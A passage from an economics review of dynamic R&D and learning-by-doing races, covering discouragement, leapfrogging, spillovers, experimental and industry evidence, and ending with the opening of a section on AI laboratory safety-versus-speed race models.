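Even in this simple model, the direction of laboratory 2's initial reaction depends on the ratio. With a ratio of 3, doubling laboratory 1's cost raises laboratory 2's initial effort slightly, from 0.411 to 0.415. With a ratio of 5, it lowers that effort from 0.775 to 0.774. Without any discounting, the fall is 13%, compared with 3% in the example. The change is small unless the laboratories are patient or the prize is large.

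The trailing laboratory's reaction is more robust. The laboratory works harder against a restrained leader when the ratio is 1, 3 or 5, and also without discounting, although its effort then rises by 11% rather than the example's 15%. In all these cases, a rival's first step also lowers the effort of a laboratory with two steps left and raises that of one with a single step left. The size of the speed-up on taking the lead varies more. It is 56% in the example but only 6% without discounting, since pure progress then has no effect.

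Other models can reverse more of the pattern. In a sample race computed by Judd and colleagues, one firm's costs are twice the other's, time runs in discrete periods, and the first firm to complete three steps wins the right to finish the project alone. The higher-cost firm takes an early lead by luck, and the lower-cost firm responds by working harder. In the worked example with unequal costs, laboratory 2 instead cuts its effort from 1.64 to 1.39 when it falls behind. When the lower-cost firm in the sample race first catches up, both firms reduce their effort for a period, whereas in Grossman and Shapiro's race both firms always speed up when they draw level.

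Judd (2003), in *Closed-loop equilibrium in a multi-stage innovation race*, reaches a similar conclusion for races with small prizes, in which players can split their spending among several projects. A player's reaction to a rival is ambiguous in general, and the player may spend more as the rival moves ahead.

There is more agreement that leaders work harder than followers. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds this in a separate two-stage model, along with fiercer competition in the later stage. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find it in a longer race. But when a laboratory experiment with nearly the same title, *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's model with human players, leaders did not invest more than followers who were not far behind, although tied players did invest more near the end.

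## Longer races: discouragement, catching up and changes of lead

In a two-step race, the trailing laboratory is always one success away from catching up, but in a longer race it can fall so far behind that the next success is worth little to it and it makes hardly any effort. Economists call this the discouragement effect. In some models, the effect is so strong that the race is effectively decided almost as soon as it begins.

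### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) starts with two firms that build up experience, one of which begins slightly earlier than the other. Each firm is either active or out for good. Being active costs a fixed amount per unit of time, and a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, so the state consists of the two experience levels. Given the size of the prize, one active firm would make a profit, but two would make a loss.

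If both firms stayed in the race, the earlier firm would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even against an active rival, and it would then never leave. At that moment the later firm would still expect a loss, so it would have to give up. The later firm foresees this, so it gives up at the start and saves the expense. A head start of one day is enough, even if the later firm would have had almost an even chance of making the discovery first. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

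The argument works only if firms cannot commit. Under open-loop plans, another equilibrium exists in which the later firm commits to staying in the race and the earlier one leaves.

Competition revives if the laggard has some chance of overtaking the leader to become the favourite, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. In their second model, a firm must first make a preliminary invention, and either firm may do so first by luck. If the laggard does, it becomes the leader and may drive the other firm out. Depending on costs and prizes, the laggard leaves at once, stays until a certain date, or stays unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early enough. The laggard's reward for making the preliminary invention first can shrink over time, because a rival with a lot of first-stage experience will no longer drop out.

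In a third model, progress does not depend on chance, but firms observe each other with a delay. In each period, a firm stands still, moves one step or moves two, without seeing its rival's move in that period. Moving two steps costs more than twice as much as moving one. If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the one with more total progress wins, and they split the prize if their progress is equal.

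Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 0.2 and two steps cost 0.8. When the leader has one step left and the laggard has two, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Laggard quits | Laggard moves two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leader moves one step | 19.8, 0 | 9.8, 9.2 |
| Leader moves two steps | 19.2, 0 | 19.2, −0.8 |

The leader should hurry if the laggard chases and go slowly if the laggard quits, so the laggard's effort is a strategic complement for the leader. But the laggard should chase only a slow leader, so the leader's effort is a strategic substitute for the laggard. In the worked two-step race, best responses slope upward in every position. They don't here because the laggard pays for the whole period in advance, and a fast leader makes that spending useless.

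The two firms respond in opposite directions, so in equilibrium they must randomise. The leader moves two steps with probability 0.92, and the laggard chases with probability 0.06. Doubling the prize changes these probabilities to 0.96 and 0.03. A larger prize therefore lowers the laggard's expected effort in this position, because a leader with more to lose moves slowly only if the laggard is very unlikely to chase. Fudenberg and colleagues state instead that a larger prize raises the laggard's expected effort.

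A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then proceeds at the cheaper pace. Firms that are level both move at full speed. With these costs and 16 steps to go, being level is worth 3.6 to each firm. If one of them were two steps further on, its position would be worth 17.2 and its rival's would be worth nothing. The lead that ends the race is smaller when firms can observe each other more quickly, and in the limit they compete only when exactly level.

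In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) obtain a similar result for a race to a finishing line. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and the rival affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all.

### Effort rises as the gap closes

Random progress weakens these results, because a laggard always has some chance of recovering. In the main model of Harris and Vickers's later paper, *Racing with Uncertainty*, the state is one player's lead over the other, and a player wins by getting far enough ahead. Harris and Vickers show that the leader works harder than the laggard and that efforts increase as the gap narrows.

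A simple version can be solved by hand. Let effort h again cost h² per unit of time, but without discounting. Write W(z) for a player's value when it is z steps ahead, with z negative if it is behind, and h(z) for its effort. Effort is still half the gain from the next success, so W(z) − W(z − 1) = 2h(z − 1). With r = 0, the value equation becomes

h(z)² = 2 · h(−z) · h(z − 1).

Setting z = 0 shows that a player one step behind makes half the effort of a player who is level. The other efforts can then be calculated one at a time. The table gives them for a prize of 10 and a race that ends when one player is three steps ahead.

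| Size of the lead | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level) | 1.59 | 1.59 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.59 | 0.80 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 96% |

The laggard slows down first, which lets the leader slow down too once it is two steps ahead. If the laggard then recovers a step, both players speed up. So a player who is level or behind slows down when its rival advances, while a player who is two steps ahead speeds up. Stage complementarity holds throughout, as in the two-step race.

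Discounting can change part of this pattern. With a discount rate of 1 and a race won by getting two steps ahead, a player that takes a one-step lead raises its effort from 1.79 to 2.61, because the prize is now close and delay sharply reduces its present value. The laggard still reduces its effort, to 0.56.

Harris and Vickers obtain the same results, under certain conditions, when the state records each player's distance from the finish. *Racing Under Uncertainty* treats time and progress as continuous and allows the players to differ. It finds a similar discouragement effect in cases where the equilibrium can be solved explicitly.

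### The size of jumps

So far, a laggard has had to recover lost ground one step at a time, or two at most. Falling behind is less discouraging if a single success can recover more. A variant of the earlier two-step race shows how much this matters. The prize is still 10 and the discount rate is still 1, but a laboratory's first success sometimes completes both steps at once.

| Chance that one success completes both steps | Effort when level at the start | Effort when trailing | Effort when leading |
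|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 1.21 | 2.65 |
| 1/4 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 2.87 |
| 1/2 | 2.36 | 2.46 | 3.11 |

A laboratory that falls behind cuts its effort by more than a quarter in the first row, but works slightly harder than before in the last row. There, its next success is worth a little less than when the laboratories were level (6.41 instead of 6.89), because it may only draw level instead of taking the lead. But the value of its current position has fallen more, from 2.18 to 1.48, so it gains more by succeeding. The leader also works harder when jumps are more likely, because its lead protects it less.

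In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews studies firms that can either make incremental improvements or gamble on a large, "crazy" innovation. Making the gamble cheaper raises the laggard's effort when the gap is large but lowers it when the gap is small. If the laggard can catch up in one leap, it has less to fear from falling far behind, and the leader has less to gain from moving far ahead.

A laggard may also gamble as a last resort. In Liu's (2023) model, the laggard drops out once the leader has a substantial lead, but before that it tries a risky move, however low the move's return. If the return is moderate, the leader also takes the risk when the laggard is close to dropping out. A player's position can thus affect the kind of effort it makes as well as the amount.

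*The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) finds that changes of lead are the normal outcome. In its model, two firms compete on price and can invest in technology that lowers their costs, while the available technology improves at random. An investment can take the high-cost firm past its rival, so a small lead gives little protection. The price falls each time one firm leapfrogs the other.

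### Knowledge that lets the leader relax

In the step-by-step models, a player between two successes has nothing to show for its work so far. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets every unit of effort add to a stock of knowledge that may bring success later. Firm 1's stock K₁ grows with its effort u₁ and loses a share δ per unit of time through forgetting. Its hazard rate is

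λu₁ + γK₁^ψ,

where λ measures how much current effort helps, γ how much past effort helps, and ψ whether additional knowledge becomes more or less productive. With γ = 0 this is the memoryless race. There are no steps and no finishing line, but the first discovery ends the race.

If effort costs u₁²/2, firm 1's best effort is

u₁ = λ(V − W) + ∂W/∂K₁,

where V is again the prize and W the value of the race to firm 1. The first term is the reward for succeeding immediately, and the second is the value of extra knowledge. When the hazard rate is linear in knowledge (ψ = 1), effort always falls as a firm's own stock grows. Its earlier work is already likely to bring success, so it can afford to spend less. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect, and it makes the laggard work harder than the leader.

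The laggard narrows the gap but may still lose. In one of Doraszelski's examples, one firm starts with one and a half times the stock that both would eventually reach, while the other starts with none and works harder at every date. The second firm wins 14% of the races that end almost immediately, and 28% when later finishes are included. The leader can relax because it loses few races by doing so.

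If knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates (ψ = 2), a firm with little knowledge has less reason to work hard. In many cases the laggard therefore makes less effort than the leader early on and more once it has a reasonable stock of knowledge. The laggard works harder than the leader at every stage in only 13% of the parameter settings of this kind that Doraszelski computed. The gap between their stocks still closes throughout in 68% of these settings, partly because the leader has more knowledge to forget.

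A firm's response to its rival's knowledge is a separate matter. Differentiating the formula for effort shows that firm 1 works harder as firm 2 learns more if

−λ · ∂W/∂K₂ + ∂²W/∂K₁∂K₂ > 0.

The second term is positive under contemporaneous complementarity. The first term is also positive in a winner-take-all race, because the rival's knowledge lowers W. Intertemporal complementarity can therefore hold even when contemporaneous complementarity fails, if current effort has a large enough direct effect.

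Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of parameters and discarded a few for numerical errors. A firm responds aggressively to its rival's progress in 49% of the rest when neither firm has any knowledge, and in 65% when both have the stock of knowledge they would eventually reach. Once a firm has enough knowledge to respond aggressively, gaining more does not reverse that response, at least when the hazard rate is linear. Knowledge makes an aggressive response more likely because a race between two knowledgeable firms will soon be over, so a firm does not have to keep up heavy spending for long.

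In an example with a linear hazard rate, a firm competing for a small prize slows down as its rival learns, but it speeds up if the prize is a hundred times larger. Judd's finding for small prizes may therefore not carry over to large ones.

All these results rely on adding the contributions of past and current effort, so a leader with a lot of knowledge can win while doing almost nothing. If knowledge were useful only in combination with current work, as seems more realistic for much research, the leader would have a stronger reason to continue. Doraszelski expects this would move the pattern back toward leaders who work harder.

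### Races without a finish line

Many firms compete for profits that depend on who is ahead, with no final prize. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, ask whether the gap between two such firms tends to grow or shrink. Their main finding is that the gap tends to move in the direction where the firms' joint payoff is higher.

To see why, suppose that firm 1's lead z changes at the speed e₁ − e₂, apart from random shocks, and that effort e costs e²/2. Firm 1 then chooses e₁ = ∂V₁/∂z, because that is what a slightly larger lead is worth to it. Firm 2 gains from a smaller lead and chooses e₂ = −∂V₂/∂z. The lead therefore drifts at the speed

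e₁ − e₂ = ∂(V₁ + V₂)/∂z.

The leader tends to work harder than the laggard when a larger lead raises the two firms' combined value. This is likely when evenly matched firms compete away most of their profits, because the leader then gains more from pulling ahead than the laggard loses. When evenly matched firms can both earn well, the laggard has more at stake, and the gap tends to close. Budd and colleagues identify other effects as well, so joint payoffs do not always predict which firm works harder.

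In this simple version, neither firm's choice depends on the other's current effort once the value functions are fixed, so there is no stage complementarity or substitutability. Each firm still changes its effort as the gap changes, but only because of what it expects later. A test for only immediate reactions to a rival's spending would detect none, even though the firms are competing intensely.

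Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, measures the state of the race by how many more innovations one firm has introduced than the other. A firm that is well ahead may invest to move out of its rival's reach and make its lead last, while a firm that is behind may invest to regain the lead or at least avoid falling hopelessly far back. Competition is therefore not always fiercest when the firms are closest, unlike in the race that ends at a given lead.

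A finish line gives the leader a reason to hurry, but only until it wins. If the race has no finish line, the leader has to keep defending its position, and a large lead is valuable because it discourages the rival from attacking. The laggard can hope to lead again as long as the race continues. A firm that sees its rival advance may therefore increase or reduce its effort, depending on whether the rival's lead still looks temporary.

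### How people race in experiments

Economists have tested several of these models in experimental races with paid participants. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) used the multi-stage model of Harris and Vickers. The comparison of leaders and followers described earlier counted against the model, and the other results gave it only limited support. Effort mostly did not vary with the gap between players as predicted, and the race did not resemble a monopoly when one player was far ahead. Players generally invested more as they progressed, so the increase among tied players near the end may have had little to do with being tied.

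*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studies races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the parameters determine whether the firms compete at all, and whether competition lasts or one firm becomes an entrenched leader. In the experiment, participants' strategies changed much less than the theory predicts, and in most treatments one player became an entrenched leader.

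The 2008 working-paper version adds that investment was highest when the players were close. Rivalry explained little of this, and quantal response equilibrium explained it better. In that equilibrium, players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more, and they allow for the mistakes of others. Real competitors may therefore change their behaviour less sharply than the theoretical models predict, even where the general direction is right.

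*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment based on the information-delay model of Fudenberg and colleagues. In Montreal, 94 people played 470 races. In each round, players invested 0, 1 or 2 points at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8, and the first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. If both invested in a round, each gained an extra point from the other's work. Some races started at zero and others at eight points or more, with the players level or two or four points apart.

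In equilibrium, tied players always invest 2. If the gap is two points or more, the leader invests 1 and the laggard quits. If the gap is one point, both randomise. The table compares these predictions with average investment over all rounds, including those with a one-point gap.

| Position in the round | Predicted, if level or at least two points apart | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
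| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leading | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Trailing | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

As predicted, level players invested the most and laggards the least, but the differences were much smaller than predicted, and laggards in particular kept spending. Their persistence rarely succeeded, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Some of the leaders' extra spending may have been a sensible response to this persistence, because slowing down is the best strategy for a leader only when the rival has given up.

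Trailing players became more discouraged with practice. Among participants who played the long races first, trailing players' average investment fell from 1.10 in the first half of the session to 0.95 in the second. Among those who played the short races first, it fell from 0.97 to 0.59.

Players who start level should finish together and share the prize, so their predicted win rate is 100%. In the sessions that began with long races, they won 57% of the long races and 91% of the short ones. The rate would be 50% if every race had exactly one winner, so in the long races one player usually finished ahead.

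Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which both had gained the extra point, which they interpret as an effect of the spillover. But players received the point only if both had invested, so the same pattern would appear if some people invested more than others throughout. The finding is therefore not clear evidence that one player's effort encouraged the other's.

Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players chose between cooperating on research and working independently. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started with a gap between them, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

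Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, varied firms' profits, their relative positions and the expected length of the race. Each successful investment moved a player's technology up one step. They made competition tougher by reducing what two players earned when they were level. As the theory predicts, level players invested more, because they had more reason to pull ahead, and laggards invested less, because catching up was now worth less. This prediction concerns only the direction of change, not the exact amounts people invest, which may be why it fared better than those in the other experiments.

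### Leaders and laggards in disk drives

Evidence from outside the laboratory gives more support to catching up. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, examined manufacturers of computer disk drives, an industry where the technological leader is relatively easy to identify. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more. Lerner allowed for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and firm turnover. The pattern was weaker where strategic interaction probably mattered less, for example when firms made drives for their own use or when many firms were entering.

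This contradicts the discouraged laggard of the step-by-step models and fits Doraszelski's model better. But the same behaviour could instead be due to cannibalisation. A better drive would take sales from a leader's existing products, whereas a laggard has less to lose. Igami (2013) tried to separate this effect from strategic motives and differences in cost, using data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to innovate first and had substantially lower costs than entrants, yet they were reluctant to innovate. Cannibalisation explains at least 51% of their delay relative to entrants.

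Neither study measures how a firm's spending responds to a rival's, but Doraszelski cites Grabowski and Baxter (1973), who found that chemical firms spent more on research when their rivals did. This correlation fits strategic complementarity, but it would also appear if all the firms had responded to the same new opportunity.

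## Learning by doing: when experience is the state

In Doraszelski's race, firms gain knowledge by spending on research, which earns nothing until one of them makes the discovery. Many firms also learn by making and selling things, which economists call learning by doing. Each sale brings in immediate revenue and adds to the firm's experience, which lowers the cost of its next unit. A laboratory whose AI systems speed up its own research would be in a similar position.

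A learning curve describes how fast costs fall with experience. In *The Economics of Predation*, Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014) assume that a firm's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its experience doubles, until it has nothing left to learn. In *Market equilibrium strategies under learning by doing and spillovers*, Eigruber and Wirl (2024) cite industry figures in which the average price of solar panels fell by about 24% with each doubling of cumulative production between 1976 and 2019. They warn that prices are an imperfect guide to learning because input costs and profit margins also change.

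### Two reasons to cut the price

In the model of Besanko and colleagues, one buyer arrives each period and chooses between two firms and an outside option. Write U₁ for firm 1's future value if it makes the sale, U₂ if firm 2 makes it, and U₀ if nobody does. Firm 1's best price satisfies

marginal revenue = cost − (U₁ − U₀) − q(U₀ − U₂),

where q is the chance that the buyer goes to firm 2 if firm 1 loses the sale. The first bracket is the advantage-building motive, which is what firm 1 gains by becoming more experienced. The second is the advantage-denying motive, which is what it gains by keeping firm 2 from doing so. If both are positive, firm 1 charges less than it would if it cared only about current profit, and possibly less than its cost.

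Suppose two firms compete for two successive sales and do not discount the future. A firm's first unit costs 20 and any later unit costs 14. The buyer always buys, and chooses firm 1 with probability 1/2 + (p₂ − p₁)/12, where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. In the last sale, a firm whose cost is d below its rival's has an expected profit of (6 + d/3)²/12. This is 3 if their costs are equal, 5.33 if the firm's cost is 6 lower, and 1.33 if it is 6 higher.

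The building motive in the first sale is therefore 2.33 and the denying motive is 1.67. A buyer who rejects one firm always goes to the other, so q is 1 and each firm cuts its first price by the sum of the two motives, 4, from 26 to 22.

Prices are complements within each period, because a firm's best price rises by half a unit for each unit increase in its rival's. Across periods the sign reverses, so a lower price from firm 1 today raises firm 2's expected price tomorrow. This is because firm 2 later charges 24 if firm 1 wins the first sale and 22 if firm 2 wins it.

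Two effects produce this difference. Firm 1's new experience lowers firm 2's later price by 2, because firm 2 faces a lower-cost rival. But firm 2 has missed the chance to cut its own cost, which keeps its price 4 higher than it would otherwise be. As in Jun and Vives's model of costly output changes, the effect that acts directly on the rival is larger.

The denying motive disappears if firms choose quantities, because one firm's output does not directly change the other's output in the same period. Among models with adjustment costs, Besanko and colleagues find the motive only where firms choose prices but pay to change quantities, or choose quantities but pay to change prices. Jun and Vives found that the static relation reverses in these same cases.

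### When a lead grows by itself

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, ask when a lead reinforces itself. In their model, two firms set prices to compete for each sale, and learning stops after a limited number of sales. They define "increasing dominance" as the leader being more likely than the laggard to make the next sale, and "increasing increasing dominance" as the leader's probability of making that sale also rising with the length of its lead.

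Adding a third sale to the example shows why a leader may press its advantage. The firm that won the first sale has nothing left to learn when the second buyer arrives, but it enters the last sale 6 ahead if it wins again and level if it loses. Beyond the current profit, winning the second sale is worth 2.33 to the leader, entirely from the denying motive, and 1.67 to the laggard, entirely from the building motive. The leader therefore makes the second sale with probability 0.685, compared with 0.667 if both firms ignored the future.

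The leader has more at stake because the two firms together earn 6.67 from the last sale when they are unequal and 6 when they are level. Budd and colleagues also found that the gap between firms tends to move in the direction that raises their joint profit.

Self-reinforcing leads reduce the firms' profits. In the example with two sales, each firm expects to earn 4.33 in total, but would earn 6 if neither could learn. Both firms spend more fighting for the lead than it earns them on average, and buyers benefit. Cabral and Riordan prove that learning hurts the firms whenever there is increasing increasing dominance, although it benefits society.

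A lead does not always grow. Cabral and Riordan construct exceptions in which a firm reaches the bottom of its learning curve after two sales. More generally, a sale can take both firms into a position where they compete fiercely. Besanko and colleagues note that a firm may then be better off without the sale, which makes its building motive negative.

### Forgetting and self-fulfilling expectations

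Firms also lose experience, for instance when workers leave or a production line stands idle. Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite (2010) added forgetting to a model like Cabral and Riordan's. They found that forgetting tends to make firms price more aggressively and can produce several equilibria.

If firms cannot forget, their experience can only increase. Working backward from the position in which both firms have finished learning therefore gives one equilibrium price for each firm in each position. If firms can forget, they may return to a position they have already left. The value of a lead then depends on how hard the firms will compete in that position, which in turn depends on the value of a lead. More than one set of expectations can be consistent with this circular relationship, even though each period has only one equilibrium once expectations are fixed.

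Entry and exit can create a similar loop, because a firm that replaces a failed one starts with no experience. The 2014 model includes entry and exit but not forgetting, and it has three equilibria at its baseline parameters. In one, two inexperienced firms each charge −34.78, so they pay the buyer to take the product. If firms expect such prices to drive a rival out, a lead is worth enough to justify them, and the prices then do drive rivals out. In other equilibria, firms with the same costs and customers price much less aggressively.

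Knowing the technology may therefore not be enough to predict how a firm will respond when its rival gains experience. Besanko and colleagues also calculated what would happen if firms had to ignore both motives when setting prices. The aggressive equilibria disappeared, which led to less concentrated markets and lower prices in the long run. But early buyers lost the low prices of the initial price war.

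### Why investments are often substitutes

Firms can also lower their costs by investing before they compete for customers. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) shows that such investments are strategic substitutes in many standard models, whether firms then compete in prices or quantities. A cost reduction is worth more to a firm with higher sales and margins, and a rival's investment reduces both.

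The profit formula from the example illustrates this. The table shows what a firm gains in a single sale by lowering its cost by 6.

| Firm's situation | Profit without the cut | Profit with the cut | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, rival does not invest | 3.00 | 5.33 | 2.33 |
| Level, rival makes the same cut | 1.33 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Already 6 ahead, rival does not invest | 5.33 | 8.33 | 3.00 |
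| 6 behind, rival does not invest | 1.33 | 3.00 | 1.67 |

The first two rows show that the investments are substitutes, even though the prices that follow are complements. The last two rows show that a leader gains more than a laggard from the same cut.

Athey and Schmutzler give conditions for weak increasing dominance, in which leaders invest more than laggards. Investments must be substitutes, the gain from investing must rise with a firm's own position and fall with its rival's, and investing must not cost leaders too much more than laggards. The firms must also differ only in their positions, so that each would behave like the other if they switched places.

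If firms care only about current profit, these conditions are sufficient when combined with a uniqueness requirement. With similar conditions on later profits, they are also sufficient if firms commit to their investment plans in advance. If firms respond to each other, the result still holds for two firms with quadratic payoffs and a fixed number of periods. Each firm's investment then rises with its own position and falls with its rival's, a pattern called intertemporal substitutability.

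The result is less certain to hold when firms are patient and there are more than two of them. One firm's investment can then change how a second firm's progress affects a third firm's later choices, and this effect may work in the opposite direction. Unusual curvature in the profit function can also work against the result, even with two firms.

Leaders may also gain less from a given advance. Suppose a new process lets any firm produce at a cost of 8 per unit, while the leader's current unit cost is 14 and the laggard's is 20. Compared with no firm having the process, being the only adopter is worth 3.00 to the leader and 4.00 to the laggard, because the laggard's cost falls twice as far.

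The ranking changes if each firm believes that its rival will get the process if it doesn't get it itself. The leader would then fall from first to second place if it lost, so winning is worth 7.00 to the leader and only 5.00 to the laggard. Whether a leader works harder for a breakthrough can therefore depend on how likely its rival is to succeed.

A learning curve that flattens also favours the laggard, which has more left to learn. Athey and Schmutzler find that leaders still produce more if the curve is close to a straight line or firms care little about the future. They say that leaders in Cabral and Riordan's model always do more to extend their lead, but Cabral and Riordan give exceptions.

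Experience differs from other advantages that come from past sales. If customers find it costly to switch suppliers, a firm with many loyal customers loses more revenue by cutting its price, so it prices less aggressively than a smaller rival. Under the conditions Athey and Schmutzler consider, its lead then tends to shrink.

A leader that invests more than its rivals does not always gain market share. If firms' positions depreciate quickly, their shares can converge even while the leader invests more in every period. The leader's share is more likely to grow when investment takes customers from rivals than when it brings new customers into the market.

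### When learning leaks to rivals

The analysis so far has assumed that only the firm that makes a sale learns from it. But rivals can hire its workers, copy its methods or buy from the same suppliers. These learning spillovers can change the sign of a rival's later response.

Suppose that two firms choose quantities in each of two periods, and that the price is 15 minus their combined output. A unit costs 6 to make in the first period. Each unit that a firm makes then lowers its own cost in the second period by 0.3 and its rival's by b. Firm 2's output in the second period is

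[9 + (0.6 − b)x₂ + (2b − 0.3)x₁]/3,

where x₁ and x₂ are the first-period outputs. The last term contains two opposing effects. Firm 1's experience makes it a stronger competitor, which lowers firm 2's output. The part that leaks makes firm 2 cheaper, which raises firm 2's output, and a change in firm 2's own cost matters twice as much to it as the same change in firm 1's. The sign therefore reverses when more than half of the learning leaks.

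| Learning that leaks, b | Change in rival's later output for each extra unit today | First-period output under fixed plans | First-period output with responsive rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 3.33 | 3.45 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| 0.30 | +0.10 | 3.37 | 3.24 |

When learning is private, each firm produces extra units partly to hold back its rival. Each firm produces less than under fixed plans when learning leaks fully, because its experience would help its rival expand. Both directions agree with Jun and Vives's rule.

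In this example, leakage restores complementarity only across periods. Within the first period, a firm's best output still falls when its rival produces more, by 0.54 units per extra rival unit with private learning and 0.49 with full leakage. The rival's extra output lowers the current price, and this effect is much larger than any change in the value of experience.

The result also depends on how firms compete. In the earlier pricing example, leakage weakens intertemporal substitutability but never reverses it. If a share s of the learning leaks, firm 2's later price is 2(1 − s) higher when firm 1 wins the first sale than when firm 2 does, and this difference disappears only when s is one. One firm or the other learns from every sale in that example, so a firm cannot slow its rival's learning by selling less.

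*Learning by doing with spillovers* (2016) analyses two firms that choose quantities while chance affects how fast they learn. It finds that, over a finite horizon, firms with fixed plans may produce more than firms that respond to each other, as in the last row of the table. It also attributes this to the balance between private learning and spillovers, but it reverses the labels, saying that private learning encourages strategic complementarity and spillovers bring substitutability.

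The labels may differ because firms in that model act on a conjecture about how the rival will react to a change in their output. That conjecture is distinct from the effect of today's output on the rival's later output. In the two-period example, intertemporal complementarity comes from the spillovers.

Eigruber and Wirl study a similar contest without a last date, in which firms gradually forget. In their reference case with two firms, a rival learns a third as much from a unit as the firm that makes it. In one equilibrium, firm 2's output is

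0.20 + 0.046l₂ − 0.027l₁,

where l₁ and l₂ are the firms' stocks of knowledge. An extra unit from firm 1 adds 1 to l₁ and 1/3 to l₂, which lowers firm 2's output by about 0.012. Spillovers offset more than half of the discouragement but not all of it. Combined output settles at 0.525, compared with 0.500 under fixed plans.

The same parameters allow a second, more aggressive equilibrium, in which combined output reaches 0.604. If the spillover is below about 0.22 instead of a third, no equilibrium of this linear kind has both firms producing. Eigruber and Wirl explain that a firm that falls slightly behind can then never eliminate its cost disadvantage, so it eventually leaves. An equilibrium does exist without spillovers if learning is weak enough. In this model, strong learning therefore tends to leave only one firm unless enough of it spills over to the laggard.

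Spillovers can more easily make firms' choices complements when firms invest in research before they compete. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the two-period example are research investments instead of output, with the same effects on later costs. Unlike output, investment doesn't lower the current price, so the two firms' investments interact only through later competition. They are complements if more than half of each firm's cost reduction spills over to its rival, and substitutes if less than half does.

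Some research also makes a firm better at using what others discover, which economists call absorptive capacity. v. Graevenitz (2004) shows that such spillovers can make the investment game supermodular, because one firm's research raises the return to another's. *Spillover feedback loops and strategic complements in R&D* (Chalioti, 2019) uses a two-period model to study product-market rivals whose research decisions are strategic complements. A laboratory that cuts back on research may then slow its rivals by giving them less to learn from, though it also becomes a weaker competitor.

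### Evidence from memory chips

Memory chips are a good place to look for such effects because producers learn quickly and some of their knowledge reaches rivals. In *Testing dynamic oligopolistic interaction*, Zulehner (2003) asked whether makers of dynamic random access memory (DRAM) chips consider how their output will affect their rivals' later output, or behave as if they had fixed their production plans in advance.

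The two kinds of firm would choose different outputs, as in the two-period example, and this makes it possible to tell them apart.

Zulehner estimated demand and pricing relations from firm-level data for 1974 to 1996, using a simplified version of a model that Jarmin (1994) had applied to the early rayon industry. The published study, *Testing Dynamic Oligopolistic Interaction*, covers five generations of chips. The results indicate that firms took their rivals' later responses into account. Assuming instead that firms followed fixed plans would probably overstate the margin between price and cost.

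In the 1999 working-paper version, which used quarterly data on three generations, Zulehner found that assuming fixed plans would underestimate the conduct parameter, a measure of how competitively firms behave, by about 50% on average. *Identifying Reaction Functions in Differential Oligopoly Games* (Lambertini and Mantovani, 2004) reports that Jarmin also found evidence of dynamic strategic behaviour among rayon producers.

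The error in the estimated margins suggests how rivals respond to each other's output. If firms produce extra chips to discourage rivals, an analyst who ignores this motive may attribute the high output to lower costs and so overestimate the margin. Zulehner found an overestimate of this kind, which is consistent with intertemporal substitutability. The inference is indirect, however, because rejecting fixed plans does not by itself show whether rivals respond by expanding or contracting.

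The estimates also depend on measuring learning correctly. Chip makers often sell several products at once, and Siebert (2002), in *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects over the Life Cycle*, shows that accounting for this affects estimates of their learning. Siebert and Zulehner (2001), in *Testing for Asymmetric Dynamic Oligopoly Models*, used semiconductor data from the same years to examine whether firms behave differently from one another.

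Zulehner's test concerns the output of existing chip generations, not the research that produces the next one. A chip maker that expands output to hold back a rival's production might respond differently when the rival makes a technical advance. The evidence that experienced firms anticipate their rivals' reactions is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular sign of those reactions in a research race.

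## What formal models of AI races say about safety, in one shot and over many rounds

In the races discussed so far, players choose how hard to work. Models of AI races add a choice about safety. A laboratory can move faster by taking fewer precautions, but this raises the chance of a disaster, which in most models ruins the prize for everyone. The main question for policy is whether one laboratory's caution makes caution more attractive to the others.

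### One choice between safety and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that much later work builds on. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the enmity between teams, and 0 after a disaster. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with reducing safety.

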